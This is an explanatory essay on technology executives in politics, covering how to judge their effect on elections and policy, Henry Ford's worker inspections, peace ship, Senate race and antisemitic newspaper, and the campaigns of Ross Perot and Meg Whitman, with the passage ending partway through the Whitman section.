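# Technology Executives in Politics and Public Policy: What They Tried and What Happened

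## Who counts as a technology executive in politics, and how to judge the results

Technology executives have tried to shape public life for more than a century. Henry Ford sent investigators into his workers' homes in the 1910s. In 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, put about $445 million into the American midterm elections, according to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026). A technology executive is a founder or head of a company whose main product is a new technology, including a venture capitalist who built such a company. This definition includes Ford, because the mass-produced car was new in his day, but excludes rich people from other fields, such as hotel heirs and hedge fund managers.

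Does the ability to build a successful technology company help a person change public behaviour or run public institutions? Public behaviour means what large numbers of people do or believe as citizens: how they vote, what opinions they hold, and whether they use public services and comply with rules. The answer is yes only if skill at building companies causes success in politics or government. A founder who does well in politics may have succeeded because of money, fame or a good year for the party instead.

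### Five routes into public life

Some executives stand for office, as Ross Perot and Meg Whitman did in the United States and Thaksin Shinawatra did in Thailand. Others run government bodies without being elected. Nandan Nilekani built India's identity system, and Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in 2025. Others spend money on elections, usually through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman have funded public services or trials.

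The remaining route is to use a platform the executive already owns. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) gives an example from 2012, when Google, Wikipedia and other internet companies asked visitors to their sites to contact Congress about the Stop Online Piracy Act. The bill would have made the companies liable for hosting material that infringed copyright. Congress received a large number of complaints, and the bill lost its support. Ford fits the scheme loosely, because he owned a newspaper but also used his payroll to influence how his workers lived.

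Technology executives face different checks depending on how they enter politics. Voters can reject a candidate or ignore a donor's advertisements. The head of a government body has legal authority but answers to courts and to whoever appointed them. Someone who funds schools needs teachers to cooperate. A platform owner can change what millions of people see without anyone's approval, though people don't necessarily believe what they see.

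### Four tests

The same questions apply to every attempt, whichever party the executive favours. Did the stated goal come about? Did the executive's actions cause the change? What expense or harm did the attempt cause, and to whom? Did the change last?

Whether an executive achieved their goal can depend on how the goal is defined. In 2022 the venture capitalist Peter Thiel put $15 million into a super PAC for Blake Masters, a friend and former employee who was running for the Senate in Arizona. Masters won a competitive Republican primary and then lost to the Democratic incumbent, as The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) recounts. Thiel succeeded if his goal was to win Masters the nomination, but failed if it was to win him the Senate seat. The fair standard is the goal the executive stated beforehand, because almost any result will match some goal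 proposed afterwards.

The harm from a failed project needs to be assessed with the same care. If a founder pays for an experiment in schools and it fails, the pupils lose a year of learning in addition to the money the founder loses. Some results also don't last. A new administration can reverse a policy within days of taking office, and voters whose opinion was changed by an advertisement in September may have returned to their earlier view by November.

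### What would have happened anyway

Credit is the hardest of the tests because it depends on what would have happened without the executive's action, which nobody can observe directly.

The higher-spending candidate wins more than 90% of races for the U.S. House of Representatives, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets cited in *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026). That figure does not measure how much money affects the outcome, because many of those races pit a safe incumbent against a token challenger, and donors like to back winners. Christopher Lee, who once worked for the House Democrats' campaign committee, told Lake: "The money followed the polling. The polling did not follow the money." His recollection does not prove that money has no effect.

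Researchers have two main ways to do better, and an invented example will serve for both. Suppose a founder pays for an app that reminds the residents of a town to renew their health cover on time. Before the app, 60% did so. A year later 70% do, and the founder announces a gain of 10 percentage points (a percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages). In the next town, which never had the app, the share rose from 58% to 65% over the same year, because the state had simplified the form. *Difference-in-differences* compares the two changes:

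(70 − 60) − (65 − 58) = 3 percentage points.

So the app accounts for 3 points, and the simpler form for the other 7. This holds only if the first town would also have risen by 7 points without the app. If it hired extra caseworkers that year, the 3 points include any effect they had. Researchers can check whether the two towns rose and fell together in earlier years, which helps but cannot rule out something new in the year being studied.

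In a *randomised trial*, the founder instead draws lots to choose which 100 of 200 towns get the app. This spreads towns with extra caseworkers roughly equally across the two groups, along with towns with energetic mayors and every other kind of town. If renewal averages 68% with the app and 65% without it, the app's estimated effect is again 3 points. Chance differences between the groups still leave some error, so a careful study gives a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data. An interval from −1 to 7 points would mean the app might have had no effect.

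The correction also raises the estimated cost of each extra renewal. If the app costs $3 million for every 100,000 people it serves, each extra person who renewed cost $300 by the founder's figure of 10 points, but $1,000 by the corrected figure.

Neither method alone answers the question about skill. The trial measures the effect of the app, but a state health department might have bought the same app from a contractor. To credit the founder, we also need to know whether somebody else would have done the job just as well. In addition, most of the largest acts of technology executives, such as taking ownership of Twitter, can't be assigned by lottery.

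A comparison group can help test a suspicion of favouritism. Musk owns Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, and funds America PAC, a super PAC that supports Republicans, so the encyclopedia might flatter the candidates the PAC spends money on. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found no sign of this, though a modest effect remains possible. The study scored each biography by how likely the writer of its sentences is to support conservatives rather than liberals, then subtracted the score of the matching Wikipedia article. Grokipedia's text leaned further right by 0.172 for 27 Republicans in races where America PAC had spent at least $100,000, and by 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparably contested races without the PAC's money. The difference of 0.016 has a confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.072. More broadly, nine in ten Republican biographies leaned further right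 on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with half of Democratic ones.

### Why famous cases mislead

The best-known executives in politics have passed through two filters. Their companies succeeded, and their political ventures attracted attention.

Because of the first filter, a list of famous cases contains hardly anyone who was bad at building companies. If seven out of ten celebrated founders failed in public life, we would learn little about whether their skills transfer unless we also knew how ten bankrupt founders, or ten people from another profession, would have done with the same money and opponents. The problem also affects more systematic work. When Broockman and colleagues surveyed technology founders, companies that had shut down were under-represented among the replies, probably because their e-mail addresses no longer worked.

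News coverage distorts the picture in a direction that is harder to guess. Spectacular failures and landslide wins make the news, but competent service on a state board does not. The Washington Post found that at least 44 of America's 902 billionaires, or their spouses, had held state or federal office in the previous ten years. That is about one in twenty across all industries, and some of the posts were obscure advisory seats. Few readers could name ten of the 44. Case studies can show how an attempt worked and where it failed, but estimating a success rate requires studies that start from everyone who tried.

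### What technology founders believed in 2017

Motives matter too, because the tests begin with stated goals. The survey by Broockman and colleagues, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2019, remains unusually detailed on what technology entrepreneurs want from government. In February 2017, the researchers contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies (16%) and excluded 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. They put the questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week.

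The founders were overwhelmingly Democrats. Some 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. On most subjects they stood at or beyond the liberal end of the party:

- On redistribution, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes.
- On trade and immigration, 87% favoured free trade agreements and 56% wanted more immigration.
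- On social issues, 96% supported same-sex marriage and 82% gun control.

Then came regulation. Here the founders were more conservative than ordinary Republicans and closest to Republican donors. As many as 82% thought it too hard to fire workers. Asked about labour unions, 74% wanted their influence to decline, against 18% of Democratic donors. A question that forced people to choose a combination of policies brought out how unusual the mixture was:

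| Group | Regulate tightly, redistribute | Regulate lightly, redistribute | Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | Regulate lightly, don't redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
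| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

The popular label "libertarian" fits the founders badly. Only 23.5% of them said they would like to live in a society whose government provides only defence and policing, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats.

The researchers used a small randomised trial inside the survey to test the obvious explanation for the founders' views on regulation, which is self-interest. Half the respondents judged whether Uber may fairly raise fares when demand is high, and the other half judged whether florists may raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% approved of Uber's pricing and 96% approved of the florists', while majorities of both parties in the public called the florists unfair. Founders have no stake in the flower trade, so a general belief in markets must explain part of their views. A later survey at Stanford University supports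 this, with 57% of computer science students choosing light regulation with redistribution, against 39% of biology students. But students can foresee their future interests, and the researchers do not claim to have ruled out self-interest.

The founders were also more likely to disagree than agree that government does a good job of running social programmes for the poor, and they preferred private management of publicly funded programmes. Someone who shares the aims of the welfare state but doubts its managers has a reason to enter public life.

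The typical respondent, though, was far less wealthy than Musk. Most were millionaires, and the median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital. The survey covers a broad class of founders in the first weeks of Trump's first term, so it is weak evidence about a few dozen billionaires, and weaker still about those billionaires years later.

### Where technology leaders stood by 2026

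The researchers expected a different future. Malhotra predicted in an interview with Gelfand (2020), *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, that technology elites would stay with the Democrats and pull the party to the right on regulation. He was less confident in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra 2023). The Biden administration had taken Google to court, and he guessed that technology leaders were also moving right on Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, though he said he had no survey evidence for this.

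Donations did swing toward Republicans. The Washington Post found that billionaires from technology and finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, and about $509 million more to Republicans than to Democrats in 2024. These figures don't separate the two industries, and it is unclear whether the 2024 figure includes Musk's $294 million. If it does, the other donors still gave about $215 million more to Republicans, a reversal from 2020.

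A reversal in donations does not necessarily mean that many people changed their minds. Anna Massoglia of OpenSecrets told CBS News during the 2024 campaign that an existing conservative faction had become more active, and that the traditionally Democratic tech giants had not switched sides. Employees had not switched either. When Fox Business published *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris*, workers at Meta and their families had given $835,000 to Kamala Harris and $25,000 to Trump. Riccardi (2025) reported in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* that almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump.

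The most prominent executives behaved differently in 2025. Musk, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos of Amazon sat beside Trump's family at the inauguration in January. In July Altman, the head of OpenAI and once a prominent Democratic donor, called himself "politically homeless". Lutz (2025), in *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself 'politically homeless'*, read the remark as another sign of the industry's move to the right. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave regulation as his reason for backing Trump, accusing the Biden administration of trying to kill cryptocurrency and then AI (quoted in Moynihan, *A Year On*). Regulation was already the issue on which the founders of 2017 disagreed with their party, so a founder could change sides in 2024 without changing that opinion.

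Political giving by the industry's leaders still leaned Republican in 2026, with exceptions. By late August, Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm had given $115.3 million, the most of any donor in a New York Times count reproduced in RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026). Musk, who had said in 2025 that he would cut back on political giving, overtook them in the autumn. On the other side, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, funded super PACs that backed anti-billionaire candidates in Texas and Kentucky, according to *The midterm billionaire war as America's oligarchs pick sides* (Mesa, 2026).

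People at AI companies have backed opposing political sides, even within the same company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reviewed federal filings up to June 2026 and found that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $50 million to a network that opposes strict AI regulation and to a pro-Trump super PAC. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had given $1 million to a group that favours regulation. Sixteen OpenAI employees had given $86,000 directly to a New York congressional candidate whom Brockman's side was spending millions to defeat.

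In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Within a week some technology leaders were planning a sharp change of strategy, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). In *Big Tech's Left Turn*, Passantino (2026) described moguls who had courted Trump for two years and were "suddenly changing their tune". Moynihan, a sharp critic of the whole coalition, had earlier distinguished its opportunists from those he considered true believers, among them Musk, Thiel and Andreessen. The speed of the November turn suggests that the opportunists were not a small group.

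## Henry Ford's worker inspections, peace campaign and newspaper, 1914 to 1927

Between 1914 and 1927, Henry Ford tried to reform his workers' home lives, stop the First World War, win a seat in the US Senate and turn newspaper readers against Jews. His control over pay gave him power over his workers that he did not have over governments, voters or readers.

### The five-dollar day and the home inspectors

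In 1913 workers left Ford's factory near Detroit so often that the company hired about 50,000 people to keep roughly 13,600 jobs filled. The work had become quick to learn, monotonous and exhausting. In January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5, as Raff and Summers (1986) recount in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* The company called the extra money a share of profits, which gave it a reason to attach conditions.

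*Fordist Applied Research in the Era of the Five-Dollar Day* (Loizides and Sonnad, 2004) reconstructs the conditions for Ford's five-dollar day from the company's archives. Men of 22 and over qualified if they were sober and thrifty and looked after their families. Younger men, and women of any age, qualified only if they were the sole support of dependants. From the autumn of 1914, a worker also needed six months' service.

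A new Sociological Department enforced the rules. Its inspectors, about 100 at first and later as many as 200, came from Ford's workforce. They drove to workers' homes with interpreters, asked neighbours whether a man drank or saved, and checked bank statements, rent receipts and marriage certificates. A man who failed lost his profit share until he reformed. If he did so within 30 days, the company paid back everything it had withheld. It paid back 75% after 60 days, 60% after 90 days and 25% after five months. If he still had not reformed at six months, the company dismissed him.

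About 60% of the workforce qualified in the first months of 1914, 87% by the end of the year and 90% by 1916. Some of that rise may have come from workers drinking less and saving more. But John R. Lee, who ran the department, admitted in April 1914 that bad interpreting had probably cost many men their share, and he told the inspectors to look for a man's good points on their second visit. The company also fired some of the men who kept failing. Lee conceded that the first visits had caused "a lot of antipathy and ill-feeling", and by July he was warning his staff against prying into "strictly personal things".

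The clearest change was in turnover, the number of people leaving in a year as a percentage of the average workforce. Raff and Summers give these figures:

| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| People leaving | 50,448 | 6,508 | 2,931 |
| Turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |

Ford's new pay scheme was not the only cause of the fall in turnover. In October 1913 Lee had already raised wages by 15%, simplified the pay scales and taken away foremen's power to fire people at will. Turnover dropped that month, though it seems to have climbed again in November and December. Then a recession reached Detroit, and people rarely quit when other jobs are scarce. Raff estimated that the recession might explain up to half of the 316-percentage-point fall between 1913 and 1914, which would leave at least about 158 points for Ford's own measures.

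The effect of the inspections is much harder to determine, because they began at the same time as the higher pay. At Ford's British plant in Manchester, the manager, Percival Perry, doubled wages to £3 a week and saw large gains in productivity. He explained the policy to Ford in 1912, before the Sociological Department existed. One anecdote isn't conclusive, but it suggests that higher pay accounted for much of the improvement in Detroit too.

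Output per worker rose by an estimated 40% to 70% after the pay increase, partly because managers demanded more. A foreman recalled that "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Annual profits grew from $27.1 million in 1913 to $40.3 million in 1915, although the company had expected the scheme to add $10 million to its costs in the first year. New production methods also contributed to the growth in output and profits.

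Historians disagree about Ford's motive for the five-dollar day. Allan Nevins, who wrote the company's authorised history, saw an idealist trying to do right by his workers, while Stephen Meyer saw a struggle for control of the factory. Raff and Summers think Ford mainly wanted profit, but they calculate that lower turnover could not have paid for the scheme. Training a replacement cost about $30, so lower turnover saved only about 16 cents per worker per day, or roughly 6% of the scheme's cost. Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, argued that the company shared its profits because it feared collective action by labour.

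After a reorganisation in 1917, inspectors visited a worker once after hiring and came back only if he or a manager asked. By the 1920s home visits had largely ended, and "spotters" watched workers covertly instead. Loizides and Sonnad believe the department had done its job. The workforce was stable and spoke English, partly thanks to a company school, and war and new laws had nearly stopped immigration from Europe. Nevins called the department a failed humanitarian effort that gave way to a harsher regime. Inflation probably mattered too, because American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, which weakened the threat of losing a few dollars.

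Ford had told Lee that he wanted every family to have a comfortable home, a bathtub, a small garden and eventually a car. He got a workforce that stayed, but it is unknown whether he permanently changed how those families lived, because most of the evidence comes from inspectors whose job was to change them.

### The Peace Ship

In November 1915 two peace campaigners, the Hungarian author Rosika Schwimmer and the American Louis Lochner, brought Ford a plan for ending the war. Delegates from neutral countries would meet continuously and keep proposing terms until all the warring governments agreed. Ford offered to pay for an official American commission, but President Woodrow Wilson would not commit himself. The next day Ford told reporters that he had chartered a liner, the *Oscar II*, and would try "to get the boys out of the trenches before Christmas".

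American Heritage's *Henry Ford And His Peace Ship*, an excerpt from the company history by Nevins and Frank Ernest Hill, is sympathetic to Ford but openly critical of his planning. Ford allowed only nine days to assemble a party. Thomas Edison and former president William Howard Taft declined, and the social reformer Jane Addams fell ill. He let Schwimmer take charge, which offended many neutrals because she was a citizen of a country at war. The *New York Tribune* announced: "Great War Ends Christmas Day. Ford to Stop It." At sea the delegates quarrelled over whether to condemn Wilson's request for a larger army. Ford caught a cold, stayed out of sight in Norway and left for home on 23 December, five days after landing.

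The others carried on without him and by late February 1916 had set up a Neutral Conference for Continuous Mediation, with delegates from six countries. It appealed to neutral governments to offer mediation, and members of parliament in Sweden, Norway, Switzerland and the Netherlands introduced bills calling for this. None of the governments acted. Ford stopped paying in February 1917, two months before the United States entered the war.

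Ford failed by the standard he had announced to the press. Aboard ship he described a looser goal, saying that he mainly wanted a "psychological" effect and that the voyage had already put peace on the front pages. Nevins and Hill credit the conference with a definite effect on European opinion but do not measure it. The journalist Mark Sullivan claimed that the fiasco had left every other American peace movement without force, which Addams disputed. Most historians still regard the voyage as an absurd spectacle, according to KU History's *Giving Peace a Chance, Sort Of*. The voyage cost $465,000, and Ford thought it had given his company a million dollars' worth of advertising.

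Ford's factory methods were also a poor guide to running a peace campaign. At the factory, he could order a new production line and correct it as he went. He had no such control over the voyage, because Edison was free to stay home and Ford had no way to start again once the newspapers had turned the trip into a joke.

### The 1918 Senate race

Wilson had turned down Ford's commission, but in 1918 he recruited Ford to run for the Senate in Michigan. Wilson wanted to protect a slim Democratic majority and, with it, his plan for a League of Nations. Ford agreed on condition that he would not actively campaign, according to the Henry Ford museum's notes on its *Campaign Brochure, "Henry Ford for United States Senator," 1918*. He entered both parties' primaries, as state law allowed, and won the Democratic one easily but lost the Republican one to Truman Newberry, a former navy secretary.

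Newberry was much less famous than Ford, so his supporters bought publicity. His committee reported spending about $176,000 on the primary, when the law limited a candidate to $3,750. Its advertisements attacked Ford's pacifism and the deferment that had kept his son Edsel out of the army. Ford had the advantage that his car dealers formed a ready-made campaign organisation across the state, as Law & Liberty's *The Campaign Finance Merry-Go-Round* points out in a review of Paula Baker's *Curbing Campaign Cash*.

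In November Newberry won by 220,054 votes to 212,487, a margin of 1.7 percentage points. Ford's 48.5% was a strong result for a Democrat in Michigan. The party's Senate candidate had taken 39.9% in 1916. In the 1920 presidential election, the Republican Warren Harding won 72% of the state's vote, according to The Detroit Bureau. The comparison with 1916 suggests that Ford added roughly eight or nine points to the Democratic share, although 1916 was a presidential year with a larger turnout and a different opponent.

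Fame explains those extra votes better than political skill does. When one of Wilson's confidants first approached him, Ford asked, "What does a Senator have to do?" He also carried Wayne County, a Republican stronghold that includes Detroit and his main factory, by 35,000 votes. Loyalty among his workers, or pressure on them at work, could account for some of that margin. Newberry accused Ford's people of improper practices in the county, which Ford denied.

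Ford's defeat helped Republicans take the Senate by 49 seats to 47. A win for him would have produced a tie, which the Democratic vice-president could have broken. Ford then paid investigators to gather evidence against Newberry. According to the Senate's own history, *Senator Condemned for Excessive Campaign Expenditures*, a jury convicted Newberry in March 1920, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1921, and in January 1922 the Senate let him keep his seat but condemned his spending. He resigned later that year, and Michigan's governor gave the seat to James Couzens, Ford's former business manager. Ford had helped to drive Newberry out, but the Senate had already rejected the League.

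### The *Dearborn Independent*

Ford believed that "a gang of Jews" had financed Newberry's campaign, according to Law & Liberty. Around the time of the election he bought a small local weekly, the *Dearborn Independent*, and from May 1920 he used it to spread similar accusations nationwide. A series called "The International Jew" ran until January 1922. It blamed Jews for war, revolution, financial crises and jazz, and relied heavily on *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish plot to rule the world. Ford's publishing company reprinted the articles as four booklets.

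Unlike Elon Musk, who bought Twitter with its users already in place, Ford had to find an audience for his newspaper, and he did it through his dealers. The company gave them subscription quotas, and some paid for copies themselves and handed them out to customers. Circulation reached the hundreds of thousands by the mid-1920s, and historians often cite a peak of about 900,000. Those figures are a poor guide to how many people read the newspaper or agreed with it, because the dealers depended on Ford for their cars and he could make them take copies, much as he could make his workers admit an inspector.

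In January 1921 Wilson and Taft joined more than a hundred other prominent Americans in a public protest against antisemitic propaganda. Many Jewish customers stopped buying Ford cars. In 1924 the newspaper accused Aaron Sapiro, a lawyer who organised farmers' marketing cooperatives, of leading a Jewish conspiracy to control American agriculture. Sapiro sued Ford for libel and demanded $1 million.

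The case reached a federal court in Detroit in March 1927. William Cameron, the newspaper's editor, testified that he alone was responsible for what it printed. The judge declared a mistrial after a juror spoke to a reporter, and Ford settled before a second trial could begin. In July he published an apology to Jews and said he had not known what his newspaper was printing. Louis Marshall, the president of the American Jewish Committee, had written it for him. Historians widely doubt Ford's claim of ignorance, which is hard to reconcile with his remarks about the 1918 election. They disagree about how much the lawsuit, the boycott and the coming launch of a new car, the Model A, each influenced him. The newspaper closed at the end of the year.

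No one knows how many Americans Ford's antisemitic newspaper series persuaded. Systematic opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so no survey recorded readers' views before and after the series. Congress sharply restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, but the campaign for restriction was already decades old. Historians can document that Ford's name and money carried antisemitic claims to places an obscure pamphleteer would not have reached, but they cannot separate the readers he converted from those who already agreed with him.

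The German evidence is more direct, though it comes from a few individuals. Theodor Fritsch, who had published antisemitic books since the 1880s, released a German translation of "The International Jew" in the early 1920s. Adolf Hitler praised Ford in *Mein Kampf*. At the Nuremberg trials, Baldur von Schirach, the former head of the Hitler Youth, testified that reading "The International Jew" as a teenager had made him an antisemite. As a defendant, he had a reason to blame someone else, but other evidence also shows that Nazis read and admired Ford.

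This does not mean that Ford created their beliefs. Hitler set out his antisemitism in a letter of September 1919, eight months before the series began, and Germans such as Fritsch were already publishing similar material. The endorsement of a famous industrialist probably made those ideas look more respectable, and it may have done more than that for Schirach. Ford shut down his newspaper in 1927 but could not withdraw the book, and German editions continued to sell after he had disowned it.

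## Founders and chief executives who ran for office: Ross Perot, Meg Whitman and Thaksin Shinawatra

Ross Perot, Meg Whitman and Thaksin Shinawatra all made fortunes in technology before running for office. Perot won almost a fifth of the vote in the 1992 American presidential election but carried no states. Whitman lost the 2010 race for governor of California by 13 percentage points. Thaksin became prime minister of Thailand in 2001 and won a landslide in 2005, but the army overthrew him in 2006.

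### Ross Perot's 1992 campaign

Perot started out as a salesman at IBM. In 1962 he founded Electronic Data Systems (EDS), which processed records for clients such as Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He sold it to General Motors in 1984 for $2.55 billion. On 20 February 1992 he told the television host Larry King that he would run for president if ordinary people put him on the ballot in all 50 states. Volunteers collected 5.3 million signatures, according to *The Third-Party Dynamic*, a book review by Dave Denison in the Texas Observer. In June Perot led one poll with 39%, ahead of President George H. W. Bush at 31% and Bill Clinton at 25%.

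Perot's main promise was to balance the federal budget. He also proposed "electronic town halls", in which experts would explain a national problem on television, viewers would send in their opinions, and Congress would receive the results by district. The viewers who responded would not have been a representative sample, and Perot never held an office in which he could try the idea.

Perot's lead did not last. He had hired two experienced campaign managers, the Democrat Hamilton Jordan and the Republican Ed Rollins, but he ignored much of their advice and would not pay for the $150 million advertising campaign they wanted. He had run EDS in a military style, and his campaign made volunteers sign loyalty oaths. By mid-July his support had fallen to about 20% and Rollins had resigned. Perot withdrew on 16 July, saying that a three-way split could leave the House of Representatives to choose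 the president. In October he gave another reason, that Republican operatives had threatened to disrupt his daughter's wedding, but the FBI found no evidence of this.

Perot re-entered the race on 1 October and spent $34.8 million on half-hour and hour-long slots on the main television networks. In the first, on 6 October, he used a metal pointer to go through two dozen charts about the economy, and 16.5 million people watched. His support rose from about 14% in September to 20% in late October. He also took part in three televised debates that month, so the effect of the broadcasts cannot be separated from that of the debates in the polls.

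Perot spent about $60 million and finished with 18.9% of the popular vote, the best result for a candidate outside the two main parties since Theodore Roosevelt in 1912. He won no electoral votes, because almost every state gives all of them to the candidate who comes first there, and his support was spread too evenly for him to come first in any state.

### Whether Perot changed the winner

Many Republicans blamed Perot for Bush's defeat. Clinton beat Bush by 43.0% to 37.4%, so Bush would have needed about 65% of Perot's voters to tie, if they had all still voted. Three estimates put the share Bush would have won far lower.

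The simplest estimate comes from Split Ticket's *Examining Ross Perot's Impact on the 1992 Presidential Election Results* (2023), which used an exit poll that had asked Perot's voters for their second choice. The other two come from statistical models, which use a person's party, opinions and view of the economy to estimate how likely that person is to pick each candidate. The researchers then remove Perot from the options and recalculate. Alvarez and Nagler (1995), in *Economics, Issues, and the Perot Candidacy*, assumed that all of Perot's supporters would have voted without him, while Lacy and Burden (1999), in *The Vote-Stealing and Turnout Effects of Ross Perot*, allowed for the possibility that they would have stayed home.

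| Estimate | Perot voters choosing Clinton | Choosing Bush | Choosing neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split Ticket | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Alvarez and Nagler | 50.5% | 49.5% | Not an option |
| Lacy and Burden | 44.1% | 36.1% | 19.8% |

Split Ticket estimates that Clinton would have won a two-way race by 53% to 46%. Lacy and Burden went further and concluded that Perot had cut Clinton's margin by seven points, but that figure depends heavily on their model's assumptions. If the Perot voters in their sample move to their second choices, Clinton's lead grows by only about two points. The rest of the seven comes from people who had not voted for Perot, because the model recalculated their choices too. When the researchers removed the option of staying at home, Perot appeared to have hurt Bush instead, by eight points. Non-voters were also underrepresented, making up 20.9% of the sample against 44.8%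 nationally.

Vote-splitting therefore did not defeat Bush. Perot could still have hurt him by criticizing the state of the economy for months and persuading some of Bush's supporters to vote for Clinton. Lacy and Burden acknowledge that removing Perot from the list of options does not undo that kind of influence.

Perot probably brought some people to the polls. Turnout rose by 5.1 percentage points between 1988 and 1992, and Lacy and Burden attribute 2.8 of those points to him. Other researchers have put his contribution at 1.5 or 2 points, or at zero on the grounds that his campaign contacted few voters directly.

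### The deficit and Perot's volunteers

Perot said he had come back to explain his economic plan, which included higher taxes on petrol and on the wealthy. Barbara Perry, a scholar of the presidency interviewed by the University of Virginia, believes his vote frightened both parties into balancing the budget. The federal government did go from a deficit of about $290 billion in 1992 to a surplus in 1998. But politicians were already worried about the deficit before Perot ran. In 1990 Bush broke his best-known promise, not to raise taxes, to get a deal to reduce the deficit through Congress. A long economic boom and lower military spending after the Cold War then accounted for much of the shift to a surplus.

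Opinion polls do not establish whether Perot made the public more concerned about the deficit. In the 1992 exit poll reproduced in KFF's *Health Care Reform and the 1992 Presidential Election*, 21% of voters named the deficit as one of the issues that mattered most to them, about as many as named health care and half as many as named the economy. In January 1996, 26% of Americans told Gallup that the deficit was the country's top problem, but a budget dispute had just shut down much of the government. Measuring Perot's effect would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and after his broadcasts.

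The most detailed evidence on Perot's influence comes from surveys of his volunteers. In the summer of 1992 his campaign gave the political scientists Rapoport and Stone access to a file of more than 500,000 people who had called its toll-free number. They surveyed a random sample, and surveyed the same people again after later elections. Their book, *Three's a Crowd* (2005), argues that a third party succeeds by finding voters whom both main parties have neglected, and fades once one of those parties wins them over.

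The Republicans offered Perot's supporters more than the Democrats did. Their 1994 programme, the Contract with America, promised votes on a balanced-budget amendment and on term limits, and Perot urged his followers to give the party a chance. The share of Perot's callers who had worked for a Republican House candidate rose from 10% in 1992 to 31% in 1994, while the share who had worked for a Democratic one rose from 12% to 21%. Among a comparison group of people who had attended party caucuses in 1992, activity rose by almost the same amount for both parties, 45 points for Democrats and 43 for Republicans. So the Republican advantage among Perot's callers was not just part of a general surge in Republican campaigning.

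It is less clear that Perot caused it. Independents across the country also moved towards the Republicans in 1994, so independents who never called Perot would make a better comparison group than party loyalists. Rapoport also said, in William & Mary's *Q&A with Rapoport* (2005), that the more people had done for Perot in 1992, the more they did for Republican candidates in 2000, even after allowing for how active they were before Perot. Some of those people may just have been growing more interested in politics, but the finding makes a lasting effect on volunteers more likely than not.

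Perot's effect on policy faded sooner. Denison accepts that Perot's supporters helped the Republicans but doubts that those supporters got much in return, because the party was running large deficits again a few years later. Perot also lost his campaign against the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Congress approved in 1993. When he ran for president again in 1996, his share of the vote fell to 8.4%.

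### Meg Whitman in California

Meg Whitman was chief executive of eBay, the online auction company, from 1998 to 2008, while it grew from about 30 employees to about 15,000. She ran for governor of California in 2010 as a Republican, promising to create jobs and cut state spending. In the primary she easily beat Steve Poizner, another technology executive, whose company had developed satellite positioning for mobile phones. In November she lost by 53.8% to 40.9% to Jerry Brown, a Democrat who had been governor from 1975 to 1983.

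Whitman put about $144 million of her own money into the campaign, a record for an American candidate at the time, and spent about $178 million in all. Brown's campaign spent about $36 million, although trade unions also paid for advertising to support him. Whitman's own contribution was about $35 for every vote she received.

The other Republicans on the same ballot give a rough idea of how she would have done without that money:

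| Office | Republican candidate | Background | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Steve Cooley | District attorney of Los Angeles County | 45.3% |
| US senator | Carly Fiorina | Former head of Hewlett-Packard | 42.2% |
| Governor | Meg Whitman | Former head of eBay | 40.9% |
| Lieutenant governor | Abel Maldonado | Appointed to the post that year | 38.9% |
| Treasurer | Mimi Walters | State senator | 36.2% |
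| Controller | Tony Strickland | State senator | 36.1% |

Whitman did two to five points better than the three state politicians at the bottom of the table, who had far smaller budgets, and four points worse than Cooley, a career prosecutor who lost by less than a point. The candidates faced different opponents, and Brown was unusually well known, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, there is no sign in the table that the most expensive campaign in the state's history won her many extra votes.

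Most accounts of the race begin with California's politics. Democrats made up 44% of the state's registered voters and Republicans 31%. The outgoing governor, the actor Arnold Schwarzenegger, was, like Whitman, a rich Republican outsider who had promised to fix the state's finances, and by 2010 he was deeply unpopular. Brown could present his long political career as the remedy, while Whitman had to apologise for not voting in many past elections.

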